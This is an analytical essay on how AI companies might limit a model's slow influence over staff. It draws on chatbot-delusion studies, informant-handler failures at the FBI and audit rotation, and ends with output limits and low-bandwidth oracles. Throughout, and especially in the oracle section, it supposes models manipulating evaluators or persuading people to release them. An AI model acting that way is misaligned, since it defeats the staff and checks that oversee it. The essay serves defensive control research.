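*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers used an AI to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed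 may be more likely to write and receive them.

The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so these percentages describe what happens in such cases, not how common the cases are. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model. However, *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 users, found that newer chatbots still show behaviour associated with these episodes.

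Case reports show that people without a psychiatric history can be affected. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer with a strong professional record who had a first episode of psychosis. She had no psychiatric history, but her mother had suffered from depression and she was under several kinds of stress. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was in touch with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never had psychosis or mania, but she was taking prescribed stimulants and had been short of sleep. Someone with no psychiatric history can therefore still have other vulnerabilities. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that existing vulnerabilities and patterns of use combine with a chatbot's flattery and false statements, though they call this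 mechanism provisional.

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, reportedly found that more than 60% of those who approached it had no history of mental illness. Because this figure covers only people who sought help from one group, it does not show how likely a healthy user is to become ill.

Few counts of chatbot-related harm have a known denominator. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. *AI Psychosis Guide*, a website and a weak source, reports that a Danish team screened nearly 54,000 patient records. If these are the same study, the share is about 7 in 10,000. That figure covers only people already in psychiatric care and counts only cases in which a clinician mentioned the chatbot in the notes.

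The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is much milder than delusion. At that rate, a company with 3,000 exposed staff would have four or five such people in a given week. The rate among staff may be higher because they use models far more than the public does, or lower because they know more about how models work.

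### Slow influence at Clinton prison

A human case shows slow pressure on a gatekeeper in more detail than the trials do. In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who ran a tailor shop there, had smuggled in hacksaw blades for them in frozen hamburger meat. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High Profile Escape* reports that she admitted to sexual contact with Matt and spoke of a fantasy of helping the men escape. She received a sentence of two years and four months to seven years.

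The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, questioned more than 170 witnesses. According to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*, she found that Sweat had worked on the escape route for about 85 nights. Officers should have made more than 400 bed checks in that time, any one of which could have foiled the plan. Guards at the front gate did not search employees' bags. Officials also had allegations on file that Mitchell's relationship with Sweat was improper, but they did not follow them up.

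The tunnelling took 85 nights, but that figure doesn't show how long the men took to win Mitchell over. Limiting her hours with them might have slowed their efforts to do so, but the prison already had the information it needed to act. An AI company that records concerns about an employee's relationship with a model needs to name a person who must follow up on them.

The prison department responded with cameras, gates, retraining and new managers, as BTPM's *NYS prisons blasted in inspector general report* (2016) recounts. Two years later, BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reported that Scott was still finding problems. Checks are hard to sustain when they almost never catch anything, and this was the first escape in Clinton's 150-year history. That history is also a reason not to read too much into the case, because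 generations of staff had worked beside prisoners there without helping anyone escape.

### Caps, breaks and wiping memory

A company that wants to cap use would want to know how much harm each extra hour does. In a four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

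But the trial randomised only the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, and participants chose how long to spend above the minimum. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer, in which case limiting their time might not make them less lonely. Taking each person's loneliness at the start into account could only partly correct for this. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

Longer studies also lose some of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and only 439 answered again about a year later. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts statistically, but nobody can be sure how the missing users fared.

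**Session caps** would do most to prevent very long sessions, especially those that cut into sleep. They would do less to limit ordinary persuasion, because the conversations in which AI beat the expert persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes, and a one-hour cap would leave room for four of them. A cap on each conversation would not be enough to stop the pattern in the delusion logs, where the median conversation was only 14 messages long but some users had hundreds of conversations. A cap should therefore apply to a person's total for the day or week. The amount of text also matters. In the basic-income trial, the open conversation contained about four times as many words on the subject as a typical covert one.

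A large company could get better evidence by randomly assigning different limits on contact to willing staff, then comparing how they judge the model's work. This would avoid the bias that arises when people choose how much contact they have, but a few dozen evaluators would be too few to detect a small effect.

**Compulsory breaks.** Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to testing an enforced limit. They blocked 625 ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and met more people in person, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break. Some turned to friends or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

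The benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day people had used AI before the trial, but it was greater for those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. This is weak evidence that how long people have used AI matters more than how much they use it each day. Early adopters could differ from newcomers in other ways, and loneliness is a poor proxy for manipulation. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

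An AI company would use breaks mainly to give persuasion time to fade and colleagues time to disagree. A weekend is probably too short for much fading, since more than a third of one conversation's effect can last a month. A break of several weeks would disrupt an engineer's work. The trial found no significant change in the hours people worked, but it did not measure how much they got done. After a break, unlike with rotation, the same person also returns to the same model.

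Babcock and colleagues suggested a form of memory wiping, but the trials show that it does little to stop attachment. In the British trial, participants easily noticed when the model remembered them, but memory made almost no difference to how attached they became. Akbulut and colleagues, in *Tailored to you*, found that closeness grew at the same rate with and without memory. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation, and people still felt increasingly understood. The forum sceptics who thought slow influence required a model with memory overlooked that the person still remembers earlier conversations.

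Wiping memory reduces how far a model can tailor its answers. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on questions designed to bring out sycophancy. Removing their stored memories of the user made them substantially less sycophantic, although they still failed about 30% of the time. The test involved no human participants. In *Tailored to you*, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster with the model that remembered them. They may also have accepted more of its plausible suggestions, but that result was exploratory and could be due to chance.

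People can undo a reset. One user in the delusion logs kept a passage of text that restored the chatbot's personality and pasted it into new conversations. If an employee did this, a manager would have reason to ask how things were going. Memory is also useful at work, because without it employees would have to explain the codebase again after each reset. A company could let the model keep notes on the project but delete what it has stored about the people.

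## Rotation of staff

Rotating staff on a schedule spreads a company's hours of contact with a model over more people. It doesn't reduce the total, because somebody still has to run the tests and read the answers. Whether rotation makes the company safer depends on how each person's risk grows with hours of contact.

### What happens when more people share the hours

Suppose testing a new model takes 200 hours of conversation. The company can give all of it to one evaluator or give ten evaluators 20 hours each. The risk figures below are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

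If the risk is the same for every hour of contact, rotating staff does not change the chance that the model wins over at least one person. At a risk of 0.1% per hour, one evaluator who talks to the model for 200 hours has a 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, chance of remaining unaffected, and an 18% chance of being won over. If ten evaluators split those hours equally, each has only a 2% chance of being won over, but the chance that the model wins over at least one of them is still 18%.

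If the risk instead grows with familiarity, the hourly risk might be 0.001% multiplied by the hours a person has already spent with the model. A single evaluator's hourly risk then rises from almost zero to 0.2% over 200 hours, and the total risk is again 18%. The ten evaluators each stop at 20 hours, so their hourly risk reaches only 0.02%, and the chance that the model wins over at least one of them is 2%.

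The risk might also lie entirely in the first meeting. Perhaps one person in fifty is susceptible to this particular model and is manipulated at once, while everyone else is immune. The chance that at least one evaluator is manipulated is then 2% with a single evaluator and about 18% with ten.

| How the risk arises | One person, 200 hours | Ten people, 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1% an hour | 18% | 18% |
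| Growing, 0.001% × hours so far | 18% | 2% |
| 2% at first contact, then none | 2% | 18% |
| First-contact and growing risk together | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, which is probably the most realistic, one evaluator and ten evaluators carry the same risk, but three would reduce it to 12%. If H(t) is the small risk that one person accumulates in t hours, n people sharing T hours equally carry a total risk of about n × H(T/n). Rotation helps when doubling someone's hours more than doubles their risk. Past a certain point, each extra person adds more risk from first contact than they remove by shortening everyone else's hours.

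Even under a constant risk, rotation changes how bad a failure is likely to be. The chance that the model wins over two or more of the ten evaluators is only 1.6%, which matters if a dangerous step needs two of them to agree. An evaluator who is won over during a 20-hour turn also has only about 10 hours left in the job on average, compared with about 100 for a lone evaluator. But the 1.6% assumes that the ten cases are independent. All ten people talk to the same model and probably to each other, so an argument that works on one is more likely to work on the next.

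To find out which pattern applies, a company would need to know how many hours each person had spent with the model when something went wrong. Serious cases are too rare to provide enough of this data. Under the constant risk, 100 people working 200 hours each would produce about 18 cases, and no company would wait for that many.

To test whether rotation would help, the company could randomly assign some testing jobs to one long-serving evaluator and others to a series of newcomers, then plant errors in the model's work at intervals and record who misses them. Rotation should help if people miss more errors as they spend more time with the model. If the same few people miss them from the first day, the company should choose its evaluators more carefully. A good record among long-serving evaluators would be weak evidence that long contact is harmless, since the most susceptible people may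 already have left the group.

The results of the AI trials don't all fit one row of the table. Attachment grew over a month of conversations, which supports rotating staff. But the effect of covert persuasion did not clearly build up over eight weeks, and a single short conversation was enough to shift opinions.

### John Connolly and Whitey Bulger

Police forces have long had to decide how long an officer should work with the same informant. The officer, known as the handler, depends on someone who has their own aims and good reason to be likeable. In the best-known American failure, the handler ended up working for the informant.

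John Connolly, an agent in the Boston office of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), became the handler of James "Whitey" Bulger and Stephen Flemmi in 1975. The two led a local gang and informed on its rival, the Mafia. The Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Justice (DOJ), reconstructed the case in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005). A federal judge heard evidence that Connolly and his supervisor, John Morris, grew increasingly close to the two men. The agents filed false reports of information the men had supposedly supplied, ignored evidence that they were extorting people and gave them confidential information.

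When prosecutors were about to indict Bulger in 1995, Connolly warned him and he fled. A jury convicted Connolly of racketeering and obstruction of justice in 2002, and he was sentenced to ten years in prison. By then, prosecutors had charged Bulger with 19 murders and Flemmi with 10, all committed while they were giving information to the FBI.

Connolly controlled nearly everything his colleagues knew about Bulger and Flemmi. Other agents rarely talked with them unless he was there, according to *Wheeler v. United States*, a First Circuit appeals ruling in a suit over the killing of another informant, John McIntyre. The Boston office even turned down a request to interview them. The government had argued that Connolly was a rogue agent, but Courthouse News reports that the court upheld a $3.1 million award to McIntyre's family, holding that Connolly's leak of McIntyre's identity fell within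 the FBI's long-standing method of handling Bulger and Flemmi through him.

A new handler might have broken this monopoly, but he would have reported to Morris, who later testified to taking $7,000 in bribes from informants, according to the Herald-Standard. The FBI also formally closed Flemmi as an informant for three years, but his handler never told him and had more than 40 contacts with him during that time. An AI company that moves an evaluator to another team should therefore check that the evaluator's conversations with the AI system have stopped.

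It is less clear that time corrupted Connolly. His indictment, as the First Circuit summarised it, alleged that by 2000 he had led a double life for more than two decades. If so, it began within about five years of him becoming Bulger's handler, and perhaps much sooner. Bulger also had money and could threaten violence. The case is famous because it went so badly, so it is weak evidence of how often long relationships go wrong.

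### The FBI's second failure, and the rules that followed

The case of Katrina Leung gives a better idea of timing. The FBI recruited Leung, a well-connected woman in Los Angeles, in 1982 to report on China, and paid her more than $1.7 million. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight* (2006) describes how one agent, James J. Smith, handled her for 18 years, until he retired. In 1990 and 1991 the FBI received reports indicating that she had given China classified information without permission. Both times, managers relied on Smith to resolve the matter.

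Smith and Leung had been having an affair since August 1983, about a year after he first interviewed her. A judge later dismissed the charge that Leung had copied defence secrets, because of misconduct by prosecutors. She pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI and filing a false tax return, and Smith pleaded guilty to making false statements.

Smith knew the danger well, because in 1984 he had led the investigation of Richard Miller, an FBI agent suspected of passing secrets to a Soviet agent with whom he was having an affair. Smith's supervisor casually asked him whether he was in the same situation with Leung, and believed him when he said no.

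A five-year limit would have come about four years too late to prevent the affair, but it would have taken Leung's file away from Smith in 1987, before the two most serious reports arrived. A successor would have had no personal reason to explain those reports away. In this case, rotation would have helped mainly by ending the damage sooner.

The case also shows the first-contact problem. Smith introduced Leung to several agents in San Francisco, including William Cleveland, whom colleagues described as very religious and dedicated to the FBI. Cleveland also began an affair with her. He maintained that he told her nothing about the FBI's work, and he passed a lie-detector test on the point, but each introduction had still put another agent at risk.

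FBI rules already called for two agents to witness every payment and for an alternate agent to attend debriefings. Smith's managers did not question him when he came alone, and in 1990 they effectively gave him a blanket exemption from the payment rule. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2013) concluded that an alternate who regularly met Smith and Leung together would probably have raised questions about them. This conclusion is plausible, though it was made in hindsight.

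In the earlier calculation, suppose that a second evaluator joins the first for a fifth of the 200 hours. Under the constant risk, the chance that the model wins over at least one of them rises from 18% to 21%. The chance that it wins over both is only 0.7%, if the two cases are independent. The company accepts slightly more exposure so that a second person can witness some of the first evaluator's sessions.

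A colleague who notices a problem still has to report it. In New York, FBI agent R. Lindley DeVecchio was the only handler of a Mafia captain, Gregory Scarpa, for more than a decade, although an FBI protocol called for two. A colleague, Christopher Favo, became so suspicious in the summer of 1992 that he began to withhold information from DeVecchio. Favo and other agents did not take their concerns to a senior manager until January 1994. The Justice Department decided that prosecution was not warranted.

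After the Leung case, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (OIG) recommended that the FBI limit how many years an agent could handle a source, with exceptions only for good cause, and require alternates to attend meetings often. The FBI replied in 2006 that it had a limit, with exemptions, but in 2010 it said it had no limit. By the time of the OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019), an agent needed approval from the head of the field office to keep a source for more than five years. In February 2024, the OIG still listed its recommendation on time limits as open.

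The auditors obtained a sample of 37 sources who had kept the same handler for at least five years. Eight files gave no reason for the extension. The others generally cited the source's trust in the agent, their rapport and the source's productivity. The FBI produced no evidence that anyone had ever refused an extension. Connolly and Smith could both have offered the same reasons, so an AI company should not accept "we work well together" as grounds for keeping an evaluator on a model.

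FBI officials told the auditors that they did not consider long service a useful sign of risk and had removed it from their scoring system in 2015. The auditors disagreed, citing past misconduct, including an agent who had entertained a long-term source at home. These examples don't show who is right, because the audit does not compare how often long and short relationships go wrong.

### Whether anyone does the reviews

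Periodic review is cheaper than replacing people, and it can be effective when the reviewers are outsiders. Between February 2016 and November 2018, a joint committee of the FBI and the Justice Department made 414 decisions about whether to keep using long-term sources. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the committee closed the file or attached a condition, question or recommendation in 33% of these decisions. In one case, the committee asked to close a source who was a child sex offender.

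Routine reviews by an agent's own supervisor did much worse. Supervisors were supposed to review informant files every 90 days, yet the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found at least one breach of the rules in 104 of the 120 files it examined in 2004. Of the 96 informants who needed a yearly report on whether they were still suitable, 57 had at least one report missing. The agent also had to state in that report how long he had been handling the informant. One manager said his agents were "spoon-fed" help with the paperwork, yet every file sampled from his office contained a breach. The investigators chose the files by judgement, so these rates may not hold for the whole FBI.

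FBI headquarters later cut the staff who did the deeper checks from 213 in 2010 to 29 in 2019. For about a year, one person handled all the reviews of long-term sources, and she said clearing the backlog was impossible. The FBI's computer system did not remind anyone when a five-year approval was due. An AI company could easily automate such reminders because it already logs who uses its models, but it would still need to pay people to read the files.

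### What happened when auditors rotated

Auditing has better statistics on rotation. An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts, and the company pays the partner's firm. Legislators worried that partners would become too friendly with clients, so US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years.

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, uses confidential data from the US audit regulator for 2008 to 2014. The sample covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 compulsory rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, the researchers found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. After a rotation, audit hours rose and fees fell, then both gradually moved back toward their earlier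 levels.

This result is discouraging for anyone who expects the benefits of rotation to quickly outweigh its drawbacks, but it doesn't show that limits are useless. Every partner in the sample worked under the five-year rule, so nobody could observe how a partner would behave in year 12. Partners may also have behaved well in year four because they knew a successor would soon see the files. The rest of the team usually stayed, so a partner who went easy on a client would have had to do so in front of colleagues.

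Preparation may explain part of the result. Gipper told CFO Dive that firms have the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one, and that they put more effort into risky and complex clients. Gipper and colleagues also found that the change was more disruptive, and more likely to affect quality, when several members of the team were new to the client at once. An earlier version of the work, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found that unscheduled early rotations were more disruptive than compulsory ones. For an AI company, these findings suggest replacing evaluators one at a time, on dates known well in advance.

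Shadowing during a handover exposes two people at once to a model that may be manipulative. If each of nine newcomers spent five hours alongside their predecessor, total exposure would rise from 200 hours to 245. Assuming a constant risk per hour, the chance that the model won somebody over would rise from 18% to 22%. A predecessor whom the model had won over would also pass on a distorted account of it. The newcomer could write down a first impression of the test results before hearing anyone else's, which would take an afternoon.

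### What rotation costs

The most serious drawback of rotation is the loss of skill. Someone who has worked with a model for six months knows how it usually answers, and may notice that a new version no longer expresses doubts unprompted or favors one design unusually strongly. Ten people who have each spent 20 hours with the model have little to compare the new version with. Experience also mattered among the FBI's informant coordinators, who advised agents on the rules. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General observed that the most successful coordinators had handled informants themselves and had spent enough time in the job, but about a third of the posts had changed hands in roughly three years.

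A company can preserve some of this knowledge by asking every version of a model the same questions and keeping the answers. New staff can then compare versions without relying on memory. This method will miss changes that nobody thought to ask about, which are often the ones an experienced evaluator notices.

People can also stop checking a colleague's work because that colleague is the expert. Smith's managers deferred to him because he was the office's authority on China, and his standing rose with Leung's. If only one person understands a model, colleagues can't tell whether that person's judgement has slipped. I don't think this means a team should be made up of beginners.

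 Two or three evaluators with staggered terms would keep most of the skill and still give each of them a colleague able to disagree.

Rotation also enlarges the group that the company has to select, brief and follow up. If that group is fixed, its members will eventually serve further terms. Ten people who share 2,000 hours equally will each reach 200, so if the risk grows with total exposure, rotation only postpones the problem unless the model's influence fades between terms. An evaluator who goes back to writing code with the same model between terms also does not reduce their exposure much.

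Rotation suits small, well-defined jobs, such as running the first tests of a new model or rating its answers during training. It can't protect a whole engineering department that uses the model every day. The company could instead vary which model advises the department, for example by having an older model or another developer's model review some of the work.

People feel less responsible for a problem when they expect to move on. An evaluator in the last week of a term has little reason to start a difficult inquiry. A slow change in a model may also look normal to each of ten people who see only a small part of it. In the Leung case, two unit chiefs at headquarters knew about the 1990 report and neither resolved it. Staff had filed the messages about it under different headings, so almost nothing reached Leung's own file.

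Managers in the FBI's China programme changed regularly while Smith stayed, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that he exploited their inexperience. An AI company could do the opposite by rotating the evaluators and keeping one named person in charge of the record of concerns throughout. That person should not talk to the model, for the same reason that people who handle a source should not decide what to do with its information.

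## Limits on how much a model can say

A company can restrict the model's answers instead of changing its staff or their hours. It can cap the length of each reply, delay replies, accept only certain types of answer (yes or no, a score, a choice from a list), or allow text but no images, speech or video. Writers on AI safety call a model restricted in this way "low-bandwidth", after the engineering term for how much information a connection can carry. Good experimental evidence supports limiting length and speed, but the case for restricting answer types is mostly theoretical.

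### Slowing a model to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effects of message length and speed during their contest between AI and elite debaters. In the first round, the debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers suspected this difference explained why the AI won, so in the second round they added a version held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds a message.

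The models kept to the word limit only loosely when told to. The researchers therefore reset the instruction every day. If E is the length they wanted, M the model's average so far and p the share of the data already collected, the next day's target was

(E − pM) / (1 − p)

A model that had averaged 61 words by the halfway point would get a target of 41, which would bring its final average to 51. A company could more simply have a program reject any reply over the limit. Unlike the daily correction, which controlled only the average, this would limit every message.

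| Persuader | Words per message | Delay (seconds) | Exchanges per conversation | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 13.8 |

The limits reduced the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The limited AI still matched these successful, well-prepared debaters, and it moved opinions about twice as far as randomly chosen members of the public had in the first round. Multiplying the averages in the table shows that its output fell by more than 80%, from roughly 1,900 words a conversation to 350, while its effect fell by only about 30%.

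Because the researchers changed length and speed together, nobody knows how much each contributed. They suggest that long, instant messages may give people less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, the delay could matter as much as the word count, because someone who waits a minute and a half for a reply has time to think about the previous one. A company could test each limit separately to find out.

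The limits also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned, each by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points. Short replies may therefore do less to prevent the attachment that grew over weeks of friendly conversation in the British trial.

A single short debate with a stranger also differs greatly from an engineer's working day. The researchers had the AI supply information because that approach had worked best without a length limit. Another approach might work better in short replies, in which case the experiment underestimates what a length-limited model can do.

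### Why fewer words might persuade less

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of the result. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 a conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

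In the earlier and larger experiments of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The estimated correlation was 0.76, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

Neither analysis proves that claims cause persuasion, since nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The debaters' results also fit the theory poorly. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, for an implied total of fewer than five. Yet they did as well as a model that made 12. Either the debaters chose better claims or they did something else that counting claims doesn't measure.

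Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why the number of claims would matter. Each claim might persuade a little, people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or more claims might give a persuader more chances to find one that appeals to a particular listener. If the last explanation is right, a 51-word limit would only delay the persuader, and an engineer who talked to the model every day for a month would probably still hear an argument that appealed to them.

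If checking a claim outside the chat takes three minutes, a person could check 12 claims in 36 minutes, while 37 would take nearly two hours.

Limiting the information a model can give may do less to reduce its influence on people's actions than on their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, in conversations averaging seven minutes. In the second of two experiments, people who talked to a persuasive model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group. Of the eight strategies compared, supplying information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

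The petition experiments didn't include shortened replies, so they don't show whether a length limit would reduce signing, but they give a reason to doubt that the debating result carries over to actions. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition. An engineer who already suspects that a security check is pointless may need only a brief prompt to skip it.

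A single short message can also have a considerable effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that one 200-word message was about 71% as persuasive as a conversation with the same model for GPT-4o, and 66% for GPT-4.5. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 915 Americans who had never had bowel-cancer screening. One AI-written message and a longer conversation with a chatbot each raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for material written by experts. The trial found no significant difference between the message and the chatbot, although people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. It did not measure whether people went on to take the test.

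### Counting bits

Information theory gives a way to compare a word limit with a rule that allows only yes-or-no answers. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so a score from 1 to 10 carries about 3.3 bits. Each extra yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible sequences, so twenty answers can convey any one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different messages.

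English prose carries less information than its length suggests, because readers can guess much of it in advance. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), asked a person to guess a passage one letter at a time, and the first guess was right for 89 of 129 characters. From experiments like this he estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter. He put the average word at 4.5 letters, so a 51-word reply carries about

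51 × 4.5 × 1 ≈ 230 bits

That estimate is rough. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter and lists later estimates as high as 1.77. These figures put the reply at roughly 140 to 410 bits. Language models can now do the guessing, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) again found about one bit per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that text becomes slightly more predictable as the reader sees more of it, up to about 10,000 characters. A long report therefore carries somewhat less information per letter than a short note.

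| What the model may send | Approximate information |
|---|---|
| One yes or no | 1 bit |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits |
| One item from a list of 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 bits |
| One 51-word reply | 230 bits |
| One 294-word reply | 1,300 bits |
| A whole conversation without limits | 8,600 bits |

Shannon's figure is an average for ordinary prose, not a maximum. With 26 letters and a space, each character could carry up to 4.75 bits, and 51 words could carry about 1,300. A company that wants a guarantee has to use the higher number. A fixed list is easier to reason about, because a choice among ten permitted answers can carry at most about 3.3 bits, even if the model is manipulative. If the model may also refuse to answer, refusal counts as an eleventh option.

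A strict limit on bits rules out whole categories of influence, because a speech, a friendship or a set of detailed instructions cannot fit into 20 bits. However, the company has to count the bits across all questions and all staff who compare notes. Six replies of 51 words carry about as much information as one reply of 294, so a limit on each message achieves little if people can keep asking. As with session caps, the daily or weekly total matters more.

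### The harm one wrong answer can do

The number of bits in a message doesn't measure the consequences of acting on it. For example, answering "Is this model safe to release?" takes only one bit, but a wrong yes could do more damage than anything else the model outputs.

Medicine offers evidence on how people respond to short answers from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category from a standard scale for breast-cancer findings, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem reliable. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,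 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The scale has seven categories, so each suggestion carried less than three bits. It came without an argument or attempt at rapport, and the readers had the evidence on screen. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made almost a third of the later ones wrong, so the figures don't predict error rates in a real hospital, let alone an AI company. But they show that a short answer from a trusted source can override a specialist's judgement.

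A warning may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. The effect of incorrect advice can also be much smaller than in the mammogram experiment. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reports that feedback consisting of a yes-or-no decision and a highlighted image lowered accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points, so ignoring short answers altogether would also have been a mistake.

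A company therefore needs a separate rule about which questions staff may settle with a model's answer. Yes-or-no answers are suitable where someone can check them, or where a mistake would do little harm. The decision to release a model meets neither condition. For questions in between, staff could write down their own answer before they see the model's. This would at least record how often the model's answer changes their minds.

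### Oracles that choose from a list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the most detailed version of a restricted answer channel. It assumes the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence whose strongest goal is to escape. It also assumes that the oracle could write at least one thing that would eventually lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that is free to write anything will write something that gets it released.

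Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its operators have judged safe. It can't send a dangerous message that isn't on the list, however clever it is. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. The logic is sound, but the method depends entirely on that estimate, which nobody has a reliable way to make.

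Safe answers can also become dangerous when combined. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Each half would be one of 32 messages they consider safe, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify the first half before they ask for the second.

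The same problem arises when people ask one oracle many questions. The design therefore requires an oracle that optimizes only for its reward on the current answer. Developers can't yet guarantee that a large language model will do this. Without that guarantee, a fixed list of possible answers still limits how much the model can convey, but the safety argument no longer covers a series of answers.

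Another difficulty is that giving an answer can make it true. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push up the price. An AI company would face this problem whenever it asked a model which research project was most promising, because the chosen project would get the best staff. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding the oracle's choice alongside another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

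*Contest*, a 2019 forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, applies this idea to a million possible projects on AI safety. Choosing one of a million takes about 20 bits, so this single answer can carry about as much information as twenty yes-or-no replies. The comparison would take a year and use up a second project's funding. The choice could do damage even if every item on the list were harmless to read. One commenter warned that an oracle asked to choose between courses of action might advise against the one that would stop a hostile AI.

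### Code and formal proofs

Some long answers expose people to very little persuasion because a program checks them and people see only the result. The best example is a formal proof, which is written in a strict logical language and accepted by the program only if every step follows from earlier ones. The proof may run to a million characters, but if staff see only whether it was accepted, they receive one bit. Staff still have to write the theorem statement themselves, since a valid proof of the wrong statement could mislead them.

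*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considers restricting oracles to mathematics. It warns that without this restriction, an oracle could give answers that are hard to verify and that serve a plan its users can't see. It also lists resetting the oracle after each question as a way to prevent slow manipulation through a series of answers.

Restricting a model to code is more useful to an AI company but offers weaker protection. Code usually contains comments in plain English, and engineers read them. A program can delete the comments, but engineers then lose explanations that help them find mistakes. More importantly, code can do harm when it runs, and tests reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Accepting code without conversation therefore lowers the risk of persuasion but not the security risk.

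### Text before speech, images and video

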